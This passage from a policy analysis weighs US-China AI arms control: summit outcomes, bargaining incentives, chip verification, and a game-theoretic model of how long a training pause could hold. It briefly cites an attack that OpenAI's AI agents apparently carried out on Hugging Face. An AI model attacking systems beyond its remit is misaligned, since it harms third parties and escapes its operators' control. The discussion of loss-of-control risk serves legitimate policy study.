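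Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced a more modest agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

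Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to the South China Morning Post. In early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

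Neither the United States nor China has agreed to stop or slow anything. A working channel between them could still affect Beijing's will to halt, since China suspended nuclear approvals in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Helen Toner, who runs the research center CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks Washington could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it observes. Her example is the attack that OpenAI's own AI agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese officials might dismiss an American executive's warning as a commercial tactic, but they would find it harder to dismiss a technical briefing on a failure that embarrassed an American company.

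### Whether China would bargain in good faith

McGuire thinks that Beijing uses safety talks to gain access to American technology. He says that at the 2024 round, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions to the United States.

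He also thinks Chinese leaders have never had a formative scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators made no substantive progress on nuclear weapons before that crisis, he writes, but within nine months of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

Before the May summit, McGuire wrote that nuclear weapons were probably the only military area where both countries would give up the advantages of using AI. The Shenzhen understanding seems to go further, since Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. But Bessent limited the ban on autonomous AI to "major military actions", and press reports of the agreement mention neither a definition of that phrase nor inspections. Neither military seems to have given up much, so McGuire may still be right.

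Dodge and Hochberg are harsher, arguing that China wants AI arms control because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of complying with arms agreements.

McGuire says Beijing distrusts arms control, while Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly prefers it. Both can be right only if Beijing likes proposing global rules but dislikes limits that inspectors could check. The record partly fits that reading, since China has founded an international AI body and asked the United Nations to lead on regulation. But nobody has offered Beijing a limit with inspections, so we don't know whether it would refuse one.

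The German example is also weaker than it looks. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other countries knew about the violations and lacked the political will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped. The Soviet biological weapons program supports their argument better, because the Soviet government hid it while bound by a treaty that had no inspections.

The Center for American Progress replies that the two governments don't need to trust each other, only to understand what could happen if people lose control of the most advanced AI. The Chinese Communist Party's main interest is staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country would threaten that. The center adds that Beijing probably trusts itself to manage Chinese developers and is more afraid that an American company will rush out something dangerous.

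If so, Beijing has a reason to want American companies to stop and much less reason to stop its own. Chinese statements about losing control of AI, which MIRI collects as signs of willingness to halt, may therefore be requests for American restraint. A bargain is still possible, because in a reciprocal halt each side gives up its own program in exchange for the other side ending theirs.

The center proposes modest steps, including a hotline, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, and a statement by both presidents. It also wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese models would then be safer. Publishing this research is one of the few steps a state could take without estimating *p*.

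McGuire wants to change the payoffs instead. He would close the loopholes in American chip controls to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China, seeing no chance of catching up, would then prefer an agreement that limited American models even modestly, and would fear being caught breaking it. In the game, this lowers China's expected payoff from racing alone.

Tightening chip controls to lengthen the American lead has drawbacks. A longer lead would raise what the United States expects to gain from racing, so Washington might lose interest in a deal just as Beijing became interested. Beijing has also treated chip controls as evidence of American intentions, so tighter controls would lower its estimate of *p*. If the Carnegie account of Chinese regulation is right, a leadership that felt further behind would also loosen its control of AI companies.

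### Whether the trailing state gains from a freeze

Dodge and Hochberg think a slowdown favors whoever is behind, because China would speed up while others slowed down. Their argument assumes that China would cheat. If both sides complied, China would stay in second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Estimates of China's lag range from about six months, in Scher and colleagues' proposal, to eight months, according to McGuire.

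Suppose China's payoff for a joint halt is 2 instead of 3 because the halt would freeze it in second place. Its expected payoff from halting is then 2*p*. If the payoff for racing alone is 2.5, the expected payoff from racing is still 1 + 1.5*p*, which is higher for every possible *p*. A Chinese government that would join a halt on equal terms would therefore refuse one that preserved an American lead, even if it fully trusted the United States.

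During a long freeze on AI models, China could still build chip factories, power stations and data centers. McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms have. That figure leaves out imported and rented chips, but a country so short of hardware would benefit from years in which its rival couldn't use better hardware to build better models.

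Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in both the United States and China. DeepSeek used about four times that many to train R1, so neither country could repeat even that run. American companies would lose the advantage they get from outspending Chinese companies, which gives Beijing a reason to accept the limit and Washington a reason to resist it.

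Both governments would also care how the agreement ended. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified the conditions under which it would lapse because it had achieved its goal. They mostly covered how a dissatisfied member could leave. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which he chose because that is the fastest anyone has expanded a frontier data center.

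An agreement with a set end date would help a trailing state that feared permanent inferiority. It would also give that state a date to prepare for, and Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to expire could spend the last months getting ready to race.

### What inspectors could check

With verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, a state could join a halt without trusting its rival. Scher and colleagues build their treaty around it. Like Barnett's plan, it would limit the computing power used for training, move AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict dangerous research. It also has more specific terms:

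- Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations are legal but need approval and monitoring.
- Outside the monitored facilities, nobody may keep a cluster equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors have physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can show what a chip is doing.
- The ban on research also covers work that would make cheating easier to hide, and inspectors would rely partly on whistleblowers to enforce it.

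The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence agencies to watch each other. The proposal doesn't require either country to trust the other's word. MIRI's researchers think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say governments don't yet have the political will.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no visible change in the equipment. They note that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of their article, from ideas raised in a conversation with one of them. The point is sound, but it concerns how people use finished models. To verify a halt on training, inspectors would have to detect thousands of chips working together for weeks, which is much easier than detecting a change in how a model is used.

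Their evidence on chip smuggling is more relevant. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with lying about where servers containing restricted chips were going, and Chinese organizations have rented banned chips through cloud services. If American officials can't keep track of chips they have forbidden China to buy, they may not find the ones Beijing hides. In a reciprocal halt, China would have agreed to help, but its help would cover only the chips it declared.

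Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that nuclear arms control is a good model for writing AI rules, with agreed limits and crisis channels. He thinks it is a poor model for enforcing them because you "cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". He would give up on a pause and seek rules that each state has its own reasons to follow, such as human control over lethal force and a direct line for emergencies.

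Those are close to what Trump and Xi have agreed on so far. Amir's argument explains why such agreements came first. A general who lets a machine start a battle endangers his own side, so he loses little by promising not to. But a state that halted training while its rival cheated would be worse off.

Inspection also carries a security risk that chip counts don't capture. Beijing would have to let foreigners into data centers that serve its army and intelligence agencies, and Washington would have to do the same. Either government might decide that protecting its secrets mattered more than the assurance inspections would provide.

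### How long an agreement could hold

Even good inspectors have to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind, and calculates how the time available to catch a violation shrinks during a pause.

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader, closing about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At the start, this learning supplies 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, and must increasingly rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs longer than six months to catch up. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed, the relationship is:

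*catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*

Here *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the follower takes twice the length of the lead to catch up, so a leader six months ahead has 12 months before the follower draws level.

If both countries agreed to pause, the gap between their models would stay the same, but they would keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a program could do research twice as fast after a year. The later in the pause a follower began cheating, the less time it would need to catch up.

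Gan combines this with a game like the one above. Each state gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. As in the version where racing alone gives 4, an agreement needs inspections to hold, and a 32% chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it. But as the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32%, and both countries pay for the extra work.

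| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Value of the agreement after inspection costs (racing pays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

In this example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, at which point the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. If the leader needs a month to restart its program after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8. If both sides also promise to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check this, it lasts until month 25.5. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, no agreement is possible at the original inspection cost.

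These dates follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. He took the first figure in the table, 12 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he had no evidence to guide his choice of how much each country values each outcome. The window shrinks because he assumes that chips keep accumulating and that the cheater can run its whole normal research program in secret. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would put most chips under inspection, so a hidden program would be smaller and slower. But better training methods would help a cheater, and the model leaves out improvements that research might bring during a pause.

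Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In his main example, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts.

His most awkward result for people who want a halt is that fear of a race can make the halt harder to enforce. When he replaces the game's mild risks with the scenario's own, an uncontrolled race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed that would keep waiting even after catching its rival cheating. The rival would know this, so no amount of inspection could deter it at the start. The threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made racing less deadly, and the agreement then holds for only about four more months. A treaty between frightened governments would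 therefore need a different punishment. Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the violator's project.

The same scenario gives a rough estimate of how much China would reduce the risk by halting alone. A leader developing AI at full speed with no rival has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and adding a racing follower raises the total to 80%. If only the follower stopped at the beginning, the risk would fall by about five percentage points. The percentages are guesses, but a trailing state would face the same problem even if they were lower, because most of the danger would come from the country it couldn't stop.
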